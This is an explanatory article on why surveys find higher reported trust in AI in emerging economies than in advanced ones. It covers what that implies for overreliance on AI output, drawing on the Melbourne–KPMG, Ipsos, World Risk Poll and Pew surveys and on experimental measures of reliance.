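# Cross-national differences in trust toward AI and what they imply for overreliance

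## Trust, reliance and overreliance

In several large surveys, respondents in India, Nigeria and other emerging economies (countries outside the International Monetary Fund's list of advanced economies) reported much more trust in artificial intelligence (AI) than respondents in rich countries did. AI systems make mistakes, and people sometimes act on them. For example, a student might copy a wrong answer into an essay, or a nurse might follow a wrong suggestion about a dose. The concern is that people in countries with higher reported trust may accept more of these mistakes.

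Surveys alone cannot show whether people overrely on AI, because they record what people say about AI rather than what they do with its output. Researchers therefore distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust* is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system whose performance one cannot fully check. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on a system's output. *Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. People can easily rely on a system they do not trust, or trust one without relying on it. A clerk who thinks the office chatbot is unreliable may still paste in its answers when in a hurry, while a colleague who likes it checks every line.

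### From attitude to behaviour

The distinction predates today's chatbots. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and navigation systems. They began with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

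To explain such cases, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust, in their phrase, "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may trust their own skill more. Self-confidence turned out to matter a great deal. In one study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

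Even a survey question about willingness to rely on AI measures only intention. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment with decision aids for industrial tasks, calls such answers "intended reliance" and distinguishes them from actual acceptance of advice.

Whether high trust is a problem depends on *trust calibration*, the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is for that person's task. Someone who trusts an excellent system a great deal is well calibrated, and so is someone who trusts a poor one very little. Lee and See added two finer terms. *Resolution* is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and *specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time on translations and 60% of the time on drug doses, a user who trusts it "about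 80%" for everything has roughly the right average but still gets poor results, because they trust the translations too little and the doses too much. A national survey question about AI in general cannot measure this mismatch.

### Measuring overreliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural data to measure *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people tell right output from wrong and act on the difference. They concluded that trust ratings do not reveal whether people can do this. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Researchers have not settled on one set of behavioural measures either, but the basic ones are simple fractions:

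- Overreliance = wrong AI outputs accepted ÷ all wrong AI outputs shown
- Underreliance = right AI outputs rejected ÷ all right AI outputs shown
- Switch rate = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's

Measuring the switch rate requires a two-step experiment in which people answer alone, then answer again after seeing the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 studies used some version of this design. Measuring overreliance and underreliance, as defined above, requires only the final answers.

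The measured rate of overreliance depends on which cases are counted. Raees and Papangelis list versions of overreliance and underreliance that divide by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Overreliance then counts only the cases in which the person gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, and the AI is wrong on 20. On 12 of those 20, the person had already made the same mistake and sticks with it. On the other 8, the person was right at first but switches to the AI's answer on 4. The person has accepted 16 of the 20 wrong outputs, or 80%. If the person and the AI initially disagreed on 40 of the 100 questions, the formula based on disagreements gives 4 out of 40, or 10%.

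Both numbers describe the same behaviour. The 80% includes 12 mistakes that the person would have made without AI. The 10% leaves those out, but it is low partly because the AI was right in most of the 40 disagreements, which made overreliance impossible in those cases. Ten of the reviewed studies used a third approach that avoids both problems by splitting the disagreements according to whether the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people keep a right first answer against wrong advice (here 4 out of 8, or 50%). *Relative AI reliance* is the share in which they give up a wrong first answer for right advice.

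*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely held the same view. That is sensible in a laboratory, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, for example, often has no diagnosis in mind. When countries are compared, overreliance figures from two-step experiments, which record an answer before and after the AI's advice, are therefore not directly comparable with figures from studies that recorded only final answers.

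People may accept an AI system's mistake because they have no contrary evidence and no better judgement of their own. This would not be *automation bias*, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite such evidence or judgement.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

How often people accept an AI's recommendations is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to how well they judge them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) demonstrates this for decisions with two options. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its recommendations, the same acceptance rate can leave them right every time, when they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, or only a third of the time, when every recommendation they reject is right.

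A second invented example accounts for what people do after they reject an answer. An AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. User X accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, while User Y accepts 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Users who reject an answer settle the question some other way, perhaps by working it out or asking a colleague, so they may still arrive at a right answer they rejected.

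| | User X | User Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Answers rejected, out of 100 | 6 | 40 |
| Final score if right on 40% of what they reject | 78.4 | 72 |
| Final score if right on 75% of what they reject | 80.5 | 86 |

A user's final score is the number of right answers they accept, plus the number of answers they reject times the chance of getting those right by other means. Y overrelies far less than X (20% against 90%), but scores higher only when that chance is above about 59%. At 40%, X scores more than six points higher than Y, and at 75%, Y scores five and a half points higher than X.

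The harm from overreliance depends on what the person would do without the AI. Someone with a textbook, a fast connection and a specialist nearby loses a lot by accepting everything the AI says, while someone with none of these may lose very little, or even gain. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines overreliance in these terms, as following AI advice that is worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. By that standard, accepting a flawed answer does no harm if it is still better than one's own attempt. The definition is attractive but hard to apply outside an experiment, since nobody observes the answer a chatbot user would have reached alone.

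Rejecting a right answer does more harm on yes-or-no questions, because it always means ending up wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues work with this case and calculate final accuracy as right recommendations accepted plus wrong recommendations overridden. By this measure, X scores 78 and Y scores 72, both below the 80 scored by a person who accepts all 100 answers without reading them. Y is good at spotting errors, since someone who accepted 60 answers at random, the same number as Y, could expect to score only 56. But in catching 16 errors, Y also rejected 24 right answers.

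X would gain two points by accepting every answer, even though 18 of its 22 final errors came from accepting wrong ones, which looks like overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same contradiction across published experiments. People working with an AI scored lower than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, but most of their losses came from following it when it was wrong.

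Their method separates how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. It takes the questions on which the person and the AI disagree and compares the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker is then limited to following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Any resulting drop in the score is *reliance loss*, the loss from following the AI too much or too little. The remaining gap between this lower score and the real person's score is *discrimination loss*, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. Both losses are scaled by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, compared with always following the better source.

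Guo and colleagues then reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But reliance loss was tiny, and nearly all the shortfall came from misjudging when to follow the AI. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better by always following it, whatever kind of explanation they saw. General advice to trust AI less would have helped the test-takers little and would probably have made the review readers less accurate.

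The main analysis probably overstates these losses because its ideal decision-maker learns from the same data used to calculate the score, which inflates its performance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more conservative benchmark and reached the same conclusions.

### From a survey gap to accepted mistakes

Suppose, then, that a survey finds far more trust in AI in one country than in another. To conclude that people in the more trusting country overrely more, and suffer for it, one needs four things to be true:

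1. The gap is real, in that it reflects a difference in attitude across the two populations.
2. Trust drives behaviour, so that people who report more of it accept more AI output.
3. The behaviour fails to discriminate, so that the extra acceptance takes in wrong output as well as right.
4. The errors cost more than the help is worth.

Testing whether the gap in trust between countries is real requires evidence from the surveys themselves, about their samples and how people use rating scales. The other links in the argument have at least some experimental support, though little of it compares countries. Lee and See thought culture might well matter here, and warned that findings about trust in automation may need rechecking when researchers apply them in a different cultural setting.

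Trust clearly has some influence on behaviour. Lee and See found that people tend to rely on automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports something similar for chatbots. Its 199 participants were given six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, while a browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. Whether someone checked an answer depended mostly on existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked and others never did. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the task, which weakens the evidence because a session that seemed to go well may have raised the rating.

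Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on AI. The same people can rely on AI too much and too little on the same day. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. In one phase, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the humans muted it. Judged with perfect hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late. In the other phase, the humans saw the AI's suggestions before giving a final answer, and they missed a correct suggestion (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they dropped a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). These were skilled players in a game with quick feedback, so the percentages will not carry over to ordinary users. Still, the mixed pattern casts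 doubt on inferring behaviour from a single trust score.

Even if people who trust AI more accept more of its output within every country, average acceptance may not be higher in countries where average trust is higher. Countries also differ in other things that affect acceptance, such as how much time people have, how well the AI works in their language, and whom else they can ask.

Some of the older evidence goes against the link that people most readily take for granted, that trusting people are worse at spotting errors. Psychologists have found that highly trusting people are no more gullible than others, and in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Lee and See cite a similar result for machines. In one condition of an experiment on monitoring automation, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people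 who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they treated this as a hypothesis for further study. It would be unwise to build much on one surprising result from one condition, but it does mean that nobody can simply assume the link holds.

Wary users who check an AI's answer may still fail to tell whether it is correct. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not.

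The example of X and Y treated every question as worth one point, but real errors differ greatly in the harm they do. A wrong drug dose can do more harm than a hundred well-drafted emails do good, while a wrong film recommendation does almost no harm. If the benefit of the help is greater than the harm from the errors, people in the trusting country may accept more mistakes and still be better off.

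A hypothetical example shows how a large gap in measured trust can produce a small difference in overreliance. Suppose the share of people who trust AI is 40 percentage points higher in country A than in country B, but half of that gap reflects sampling and how people answer surveys, leaving 20 points. Suppose also that each 10 points of trraises acceptance of AI output by 2 points, equally for right and wrong answers. Users in country A then accept 4 percentage points more of the AI's answers. If the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, they accept 3.2 more right answers and 0.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The increase in wrong answers would be larger if trust had a stronger effect on behaviour or the AI were less accurate. Whether country A's users are better off still depends on how they would have answered those four questions without the AI, and on how much harm a wrong answer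 does.

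## The Melbourne–KPMG survey of 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the survey, which was partly funded by KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. In emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

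All the respondents came from online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The panel company Dynata supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 people per country, roughly matched to the national population on age, gender and region. Translators put the questionnaire into local languages, and others translated it back into English to catch changes of meaning. The researchers excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. The samples from emerging economies contained too many graduates, but the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

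### What counted as trust

The trust score combined seven questions about willingness, each answered on a seven-point scale. For example, respondents rated how willing they were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share personal information so that an AI system could do something for them, and to trust AI systems.

Only some of these questions concern reliance on output, and people were less willing to rely on output than to share information. For AI in healthcare, 48% were willing to rely on the output and 57% to share information. A high score could therefore partly reflect a relaxed attitude to privacy. Even the questions about relying on output measure only intended reliance.

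The score also covers more than chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four topics: AI in general, generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Only about a quarter of the sample, or about 250 people per country, answered the trust questions about generative AI. Respondents assigned to the medical or hiring systems read that a doctor or manager would use the output. "Relying" on such a system means something like going along with a doctor who has consulted it, which is very different from pasting a chatbot's answer into an essay.

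Across all countries, 52% of respondents were willing to trust healthcare AI, 45% AI in general, 44% generative AI and 42% hiring AI. Healthcare AI was the most trusted in 42 of the 47 countries.

The gap appears on other questions too. Respondents in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to regard AI systems as trustworthy (69% against 52%) and to accept their use at least moderately (84% against 65%). Among employees, 63% in emerging economies trusted AI for work, against 45% in advanced ones. But these results do not independently confirm the gap, because the same people answered all the questions, and anyone inclined to pick the positive end of a scale would have done so throughout.

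### How large the gap is, and who is in it

Average trust was highest in Nigeria (5.3 out of 7) and India (5.2) and lowest in Finland (3.2). The country scores average about 4.5 for emerging economies and 3.8 for advanced ones.

That sounds smaller than 57% against 39%, but both descriptions are correct. The percentages count everyone who is at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI. That cutoff is just above the middle of the scale and close to most countries' averages, so a modest shift in attitude can move many people across it. In emerging economies, the other 43% of respondents were unwilling to trust AI or undecided.

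Much of the gap comes from six countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a summary of the survey, identifies China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as consistently high on trust, use and optimism. The other 11 emerging economies average about 4.2, so excluding the six shrinks the gap from about 0.6 points to 0.4.

The two groups also overlap. Norway, an advanced economy, scores 4.4, the same as Brazil, Costa Rica and Türkiye, while Latvia, Singapore and Spain score 4.3. Poland counts as an emerging economy but scores 3.8, the same as the United States and Denmark. Only 41% of Poles were willing to trust AI, the lowest share in the emerging group. Economic group is therefore a poor predictor of the scores for Norway and Poland.

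The "emerging" group includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income. Grouping the countries by their World Bank income class at the time of the survey gives a different view of the same scores.

| Group | Countries | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging, lower-middle-income | Egypt, India, Nigeria | 5.1 |
| Emerging, upper-middle-income | Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye | 4.4 |
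| Emerging, high-income | Chile, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 4.2 |
| Advanced, all high-income | The other 30 | 3.8 |

The survey included no country that the World Bank then classed as low-income, such as Uganda or Mozambique. Its evidence on lower-income countries more broadly comes from about 3,000 internet users in Egypt, India and Nigeria. They reported the most trust of any group in the table, but three countries are too few to show that trust rises as income falls. Income also doesn't fully explain the differences in trust, since the United Arab Emirates (4.8) is far richer than Colombia (4.0) and scores much higher. The survey didn't cover Pakistan or Kenya, where researchers have since tested AI advice in the field.

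### Unchecked use at work

Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees who used AI how often they had relied on its output at work without evaluating the information. In total, 66% had done so (24% rarely and 42% sometimes, often or very often), and 34% said they never had. AI had also led 56% to make mistakes in their work, including 25% who had done so only rarely.

Overreliance requires the output to be wrong, so it differs from unchecked use. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes and sends them unread has used AI without checking, but may have lost nothing. Another employee might read a chatbot's false statistic carefully, find it plausible and put it in a report. That employee has overrelied on AI but could truthfully answer "never" to the survey question.

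The question also doesn't account for how often people use AI. People who use it more have more chances to skip a check, so they are more likely to have done so at least once, even if they are just as careful each time. If an employee has an independent 2% chance of skipping the check on each use, the chance of having skipped at least one is 18% after 10 uses and 98% after 200.

This may help explain why employees with some AI education or training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46% of those without). They were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%), for example by verifying its output before using it. Both findings can be true if trained employees use AI a lot and usually, but not always, check its output. They may also be better at noticing that they broke a rule, or more willing to admit it.

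Exposure cannot be the full explanation, because a difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI at work. That difference was small, as training explained about 3% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not. The 63% and 46% also combine unchecked use with behaviour such as breaking company policy, uploading confidential data and passing off AI text as one's own, and they include people who did these things only rarely. They are therefore not evidence that training makes people worse at catching errors.

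### Unchecked use by country

The main report gives unchecked use only for all countries together, and breaks down the broader measure of complacent and inappropriate use by age, income and training. National figures for unchecked use appear in separate country snapshots (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). The share of employees who had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy was 81% in India, 78% in China, 57% in Australia and 51% in New Zealand.

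| | Relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy | Made mistakes due to AI | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 81% | 73% | 5.2 |
| China | 78% | 73% | 5.0 |
| Australia | 57% | 59% | 3.6 |
| New Zealand | 51% | 46% | 3.6 |
| All 47 countries | 66% | 56% | 4.1 |

These figures match the concern about overreliance more closely than any others in the survey. In the two countries with much higher trust, far more employees reported using AI output without checking it, and more employees reported mistakes. The national percentages presumably include people who answered "rarely", as the pooled 66% does.

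Four countries, two from each end of the trust ranking, are too few to show how closely trust and unchecked use are correlated across all 47. Differences in how often people use AI probably also distort the comparison severely. In emerging economies, 24% of employees used AI at work daily and 15% never used it, compared with 12% and 35% in advanced economies. Among employees who used AI at work, about 28% in emerging economies and 18% in advanced ones used it daily. An Indian employee who has used AI every day for a year has had many more opportunities to skip a check, and to make a mistake, than an Australian who uses it once a month. It would be fairer to compare the share of AI outputs that people checked, or at least to compare employees who use AI equally often.

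The mistake figures are also hard to interpret because people can report only the mistakes they know about, and those who never check the output may never find out. In Australia, slightly more employees reported mistakes (59%) than unchecked use (57%), so at least a few must have made mistakes despite saying they always evaluated the output. India's rate of unchecked use was 24 percentage points higher than Australia's, but its rate of reported mistakes was 14 points higher. This could be because much of the extra unchecked use was harmless, or because more of the resulting errors went unnoticed.

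### Whether trusting employees check less

Comparing individuals avoids some of these difficulties. Gillespie and colleagues modelled which employees engage critically with AI. Among employees who were alike on the other factors in the model, those whose trust in AI at work was one standard deviation higher scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on critical engagement (standardised coefficient −0.24). The coefficients were +0.41 for self-rated AI literacy and +0.21 for experiencing performance benefits from AI.

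The negative coefficient supports the idea that trust makes people less careful, although a one-off survey cannot show which causes which. Trusting employees do not necessarily check less overall, because they also tend to know more about AI and report more benefits from it, and both are associated with more checking.

A rough calculation shows how far the two effects cancel out. In a model with standardised variables, the plain correlation between trust and critical engagement equals trust's own coefficient plus, for each other factor, its coefficient multiplied by its correlation with trust. Trust had correlations of 0.23 to 0.45 with the various measures of literacy and training, and 0.53 with positive impacts of AI at work. Leaving out two weaker factors:

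- With the lower literacy correlation: −0.24 + (0.41 × 0.23) + (0.21 × 0.53) ≈ −0.03
- With the higher literacy correlation: −0.24 + (0.41 × 0.45) + (0.21 × 0.53) ≈ +0.06

Both results are close to zero. The calculation is crude because the correlations and the model use slightly different measures and groups of employees. Still, it suggests that an employee's trust in AI, on its own, predicts very little about how carefully they say they check it.

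Respondents in the high-trust countries also report more AI training, knowledge and benefits. Their extra literacy could offset some or all of the effect of extra trust on overreliance, but not if they simply rate themselves more generously. The survey included one small test of knowledge, which asked whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Respondents in emerging economies did better on it (70% aware against 61%), but knowing which products use AI is not much help in spotting false output, such as an invented court case.

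### The fall in trust between 2022 and 2024

The same research programme had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, with declines in 12 of the 17 countries. The share who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%.

Brazil had one of the largest drops. Willingness to rely on AI fell there from 67% to 53%, and the share of people who felt worried about it rose from 49% to 75%. The share who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% two years later. Over the same period, Brazilian employees' use of AI at work rose from 77% to 85%, which means many were using something they had become more nervous about.

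Japan had an even larger fall, from 43% to 21%. Only four of the 17 countries are emerging economies: Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Average willingness to rely on AI fell by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale both in these four countries and in the 13 advanced economies. The emerging economies therefore remained about one point more willing to rely on AI than the advanced ones.

Gillespie and colleagues think that experience with AI, including its fabricated answers, has probably led people to rely on it more thoughtfully. They describe the fall in trust at work as "a healthy recalibration". That is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it, because they surveyed different people in the two years and so cannot tell whether the people who used AI more were the ones who lost trust. The comparison also leaves out the questions about generative AI, which they asked only in 2024.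 The explanation does not fit the differences between countries, since India and Nigeria had both the highest regular use of AI (92%) and the highest trust.

Calling the decline in trust "healthy" also assumes that people trusted AI too much in 2022. AI systems improved considerably between the two surveys, so the decline could just as well mean that people's trust became less well calibrated.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

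The Melbourne fieldwork is almost two years old, but the polling company Ipsos runs a similar survey every year. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), the fifth edition of its AI Monitor, covers 32 countries. The geographical pattern is broadly similar. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

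The pattern also extends to countries that the Melbourne team did not survey. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which summarises the 2025 edition, lists Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia among the countries most excited about AI.

But excitement about AI is different from trust in it, and the Melbourne data show how far such attitudes can diverge. Respondents in Colombia and Egypt expected the same benefit from AI (3.9 out of 5), yet Colombians scored 4.0 out of 7 on trust and Egyptians 4.9. Argentina and Chile resemble Colombia, with high expectations and middling trust. These Latin American countries are close to Egypt on expected benefits but closer to South Korea or Greece on trust. The Ipsos results therefore support the finding that optimism about AI varies by region, but they are weak evidence about the size of the trust gap, and weaker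 still about reliance.

Ipsos's regions also mix emerging and advanced economies. Asia includes Japan, where trust averaged only 3.5 in the Melbourne survey, as well as India and China. Europe includes Poland, Hungary and Romania, which the International Monetary Fund counts as emerging. So a difference between Asia and Europe does not show whether people in emerging economies trust AI more.

The two surveys show different trends. Ipsos found that attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 editions, after ChatGPT was released, and have changed little since. Its averages for 2025 were 52% excited and 53% nervous, and the two were almost equal again in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, compares the Ipsos results for 2022 and 2025 and shows that the share of people who said AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many of the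 30 countries. By contrast, when Gillespie and colleagues asked people to weigh benefits against risks, average scores fell between 2022 and 2024 in 15 of their 17 countries.

Differences in timing and in the countries surveyed may explain some of this, but the questions probably matter too. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, whereas two-thirds of the Melbourne respondents in this comparison were thinking about medical AI or software that helps managers decide whom to hire. Someone can like a translation app and still not want a computer to rank their job application.

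## Polls that also reach people offline

Everyone in the Melbourne–KPMG survey was online and had signed up to answer questionnaires. In Norway nearly every adult uses the internet, but in India or Nigeria such a survey misses a large part of the population. Other polls use probability samples, in which every member of the population, including people who are offline, has a known chance of selection. In these polls the gap between emerging and advanced economies is often smaller, and on one question it is reversed.

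### The World Risk Poll

*World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), from the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. The polling company Gallup interviewed them and asked whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% expected it mostly to help and 28% expected it mostly to harm, while 30% had no opinion or didn't know.

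Pessimism about AI was most common in some of the world's poorest regions. In Eastern Africa, 51% of people expected AI to mostly do harm and 22% expected it to mostly help. In Kenya, 57% expected mostly harm. More people also expected harm than help in the other three African regions and, narrowly, in Southern Asia (36% against 31%). In Eastern Asia, only 13% expected mostly harm. The differences are smaller when countries are grouped by income. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected mostly harm, six or seven points above the world figure.

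The Melbourne survey's lack of offline respondents cannot fully explain why this looks like the reverse of its result. Finland had the lowest trust score of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey but was among the most optimistic in the World Risk Poll, where 67% of Finns expected AI to mostly help and 19% expected it to mostly harm. Japan also scored low in the Melbourne survey, but its figures in the World Risk Poll were 62% and 13%. The great majority of Finns and Japanese are online, so something other than coverage must explain why the two surveys differ in these countries.

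The question's wording is a likely explanation. It described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked for a forecast about society. A Kenyan who expects robots to take jobs could still be happy to use a translation app. The interviews also took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so hardly anyone was thinking of a chatbot. The same poll asked whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver, which is closer to trust as a willingness to depend on a system. Only 27% said they would, and the share did not exceed 45% in any country.

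The regional ranking was also different two years earlier. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) describes an Oxford analysis of the 2019 poll, which covered 154,195 people in 142 countries. The share expecting mostly harm was highest in Latin America and the Caribbean (49%), North America (47%) and Europe (43%), and lowest in East Asia (11%). In 2021 it was 34% in both North America and Latin America. But across the countries polled in both years, the overall share fell only slightly, from 30% to 28%.

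Opinion may have shifted in opposite directions in different regions. The Oxford researchers may also have grouped countries differently, which matters because a single figure for Africa would not show Eastern Africa's result separately. East Asian optimism appears in both waves, but the finding that the poorest regions are the most wary appears only in the second, so that finding calls for more caution.

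### Coverage bias

Coverage bias is the error that arises when a survey leaves out part of the population and that part holds different views. For a survey that reaches only people online, it equals:

share of people offline × (figure for people online − figure for people offline)

Suppose that 30% of people in a country are online and that 70% of them are optimistic about AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. A perfectly conducted online survey would report 70%. The figure for the whole country is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 35 = 45.5%, so the survey is 24.5 points too high, and a larger sample would not reduce the error. In a country where 95% of people are online, the same difference of opinion would produce an error of less than two points. Coverage bias can therefore create a gap in survey results between a poor country and a rich one even if opinion in the two is identical.

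The World Risk Poll interviewed people with and without internet access, so it suggests how large the error from polling only people online might be. Among people with access, 44% expected AI to mostly help and 26% expected it to mostly harm, compared with 28% and 32% among people without access. Schooling does not fully explain the difference. Of all people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI to mostly help, but the share rose to 43% among those in this group who had internet access.

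In 2021, 41% of people in lower-middle-income countries and 76% in upper-middle-income countries had used the internet in the past month. Multiplying the share who had not by the 16-point difference in optimism (44% minus 28%) gives an error of about 9 points for a typical lower-middle-income country and about 4 for an upper-middle-income one. The gap in the Melbourne survey was 18 points (57% against 39%), and only three of its 17 emerging economies were lower-middle-income.

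So leaving out offline people probably explains less than half of that gap, though this is a rough estimate. The 16 points come from a different question. They also compare people worldwide, so they partly reflect East Asians being both more optimistic and more likely to be online than East Africans. Many more people have come online since 2021, which would make the error from leaving out offline people smaller today.

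Panel members also differ from other internet users, which could add to the error. In the Melbourne survey, 87% of Indian respondents and 78% of Nigerian respondents had degrees. The great majority of Indian adults have no degree, but only about 130 of the roughly 1,000 Indian respondents were in that group. Each respondent answered the trust questions about one of four kinds of AI, so only about 30 of those 130 would have answered them about generative AI.

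The gap remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, so emerging economies did not score higher merely because their samples contained more young graduates. But no adjustment can supply the answers of people a survey never reached. A 45-year-old without a degree who fills in online questionnaires is a poor stand-in for a 45-year-old farmer who has never used the internet. Age and education do not capture that difference, as the World Risk Poll's figures for people with little schooling show. They also do not capture why people join a panel, and one reason might be an interest in technology.

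This is a serious problem for claims about what Nigerians think. It matters less for overreliance, because people without internet access rarely use chatbots and the relevant comparison is between AI users in different countries. But graduates on survey panels are not typical of AI users either, and people who come online over the next few years will probably resemble these graduates even less.

### Low concern without high excitement

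In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 5,023 adults in the United States and 28,333 in the other 24 countries.

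Pew's medians across all 25 countries were 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% mainly excited. Splitting the countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification shows very little of the Melbourne gap. The median share who were mainly concerned was 32% in the 11 emerging economies and 37% in the 14 advanced ones, and the median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Leaving out people who gave no answer changes the figures only slightly, to 34% in emerging economies and 38% in advanced ones for concern, and 18% and 16% for excitement.

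Several countries also don't fit the simple pattern. Brazilians (48% mainly concerned) were about as worried as Australians (49%). South Koreans were the least worried (16%) and Israelis the most excited (29%), although both countries are advanced economies.

India and Nigeria stand out for low concern, but few people in either country were mainly excited. In India, 19% were mainly concerned, the second-lowest share in the survey, and 16% were mainly excited, which was the median. In Nigeria, which had the highest trust score in the Melbourne survey, 20% were mainly excited, slightly fewer than in Sweden (22%). The table shows what many of the remaining respondents answered.

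| | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI | Heard a little | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% | 32% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 44% | 32% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 12% | 36% | 49% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 47% | 48% | 5% |

About a quarter of respondents in India and a fifth in Nigeria gave no answer about concern or excitement. Excluding them raises concern to 26% in India and 30% in Nigeria, and excitement to 22% and 25%. Both countries then look somewhat more positive than the median, but still far from the Melbourne scores.

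Many of the answers also came from people who had heard nothing about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it and another 3% did not answer the question about awareness. Only 9% declined to say how AI made them feel, so at least 43% of Kenyan adults gave an opinion about AI without having said that they had heard of it. The same subtraction gives at least 28% in India and 19% in Nigeria. Those among them who answered "equally concerned and excited" may have been doing little more than being polite to the interviewer.

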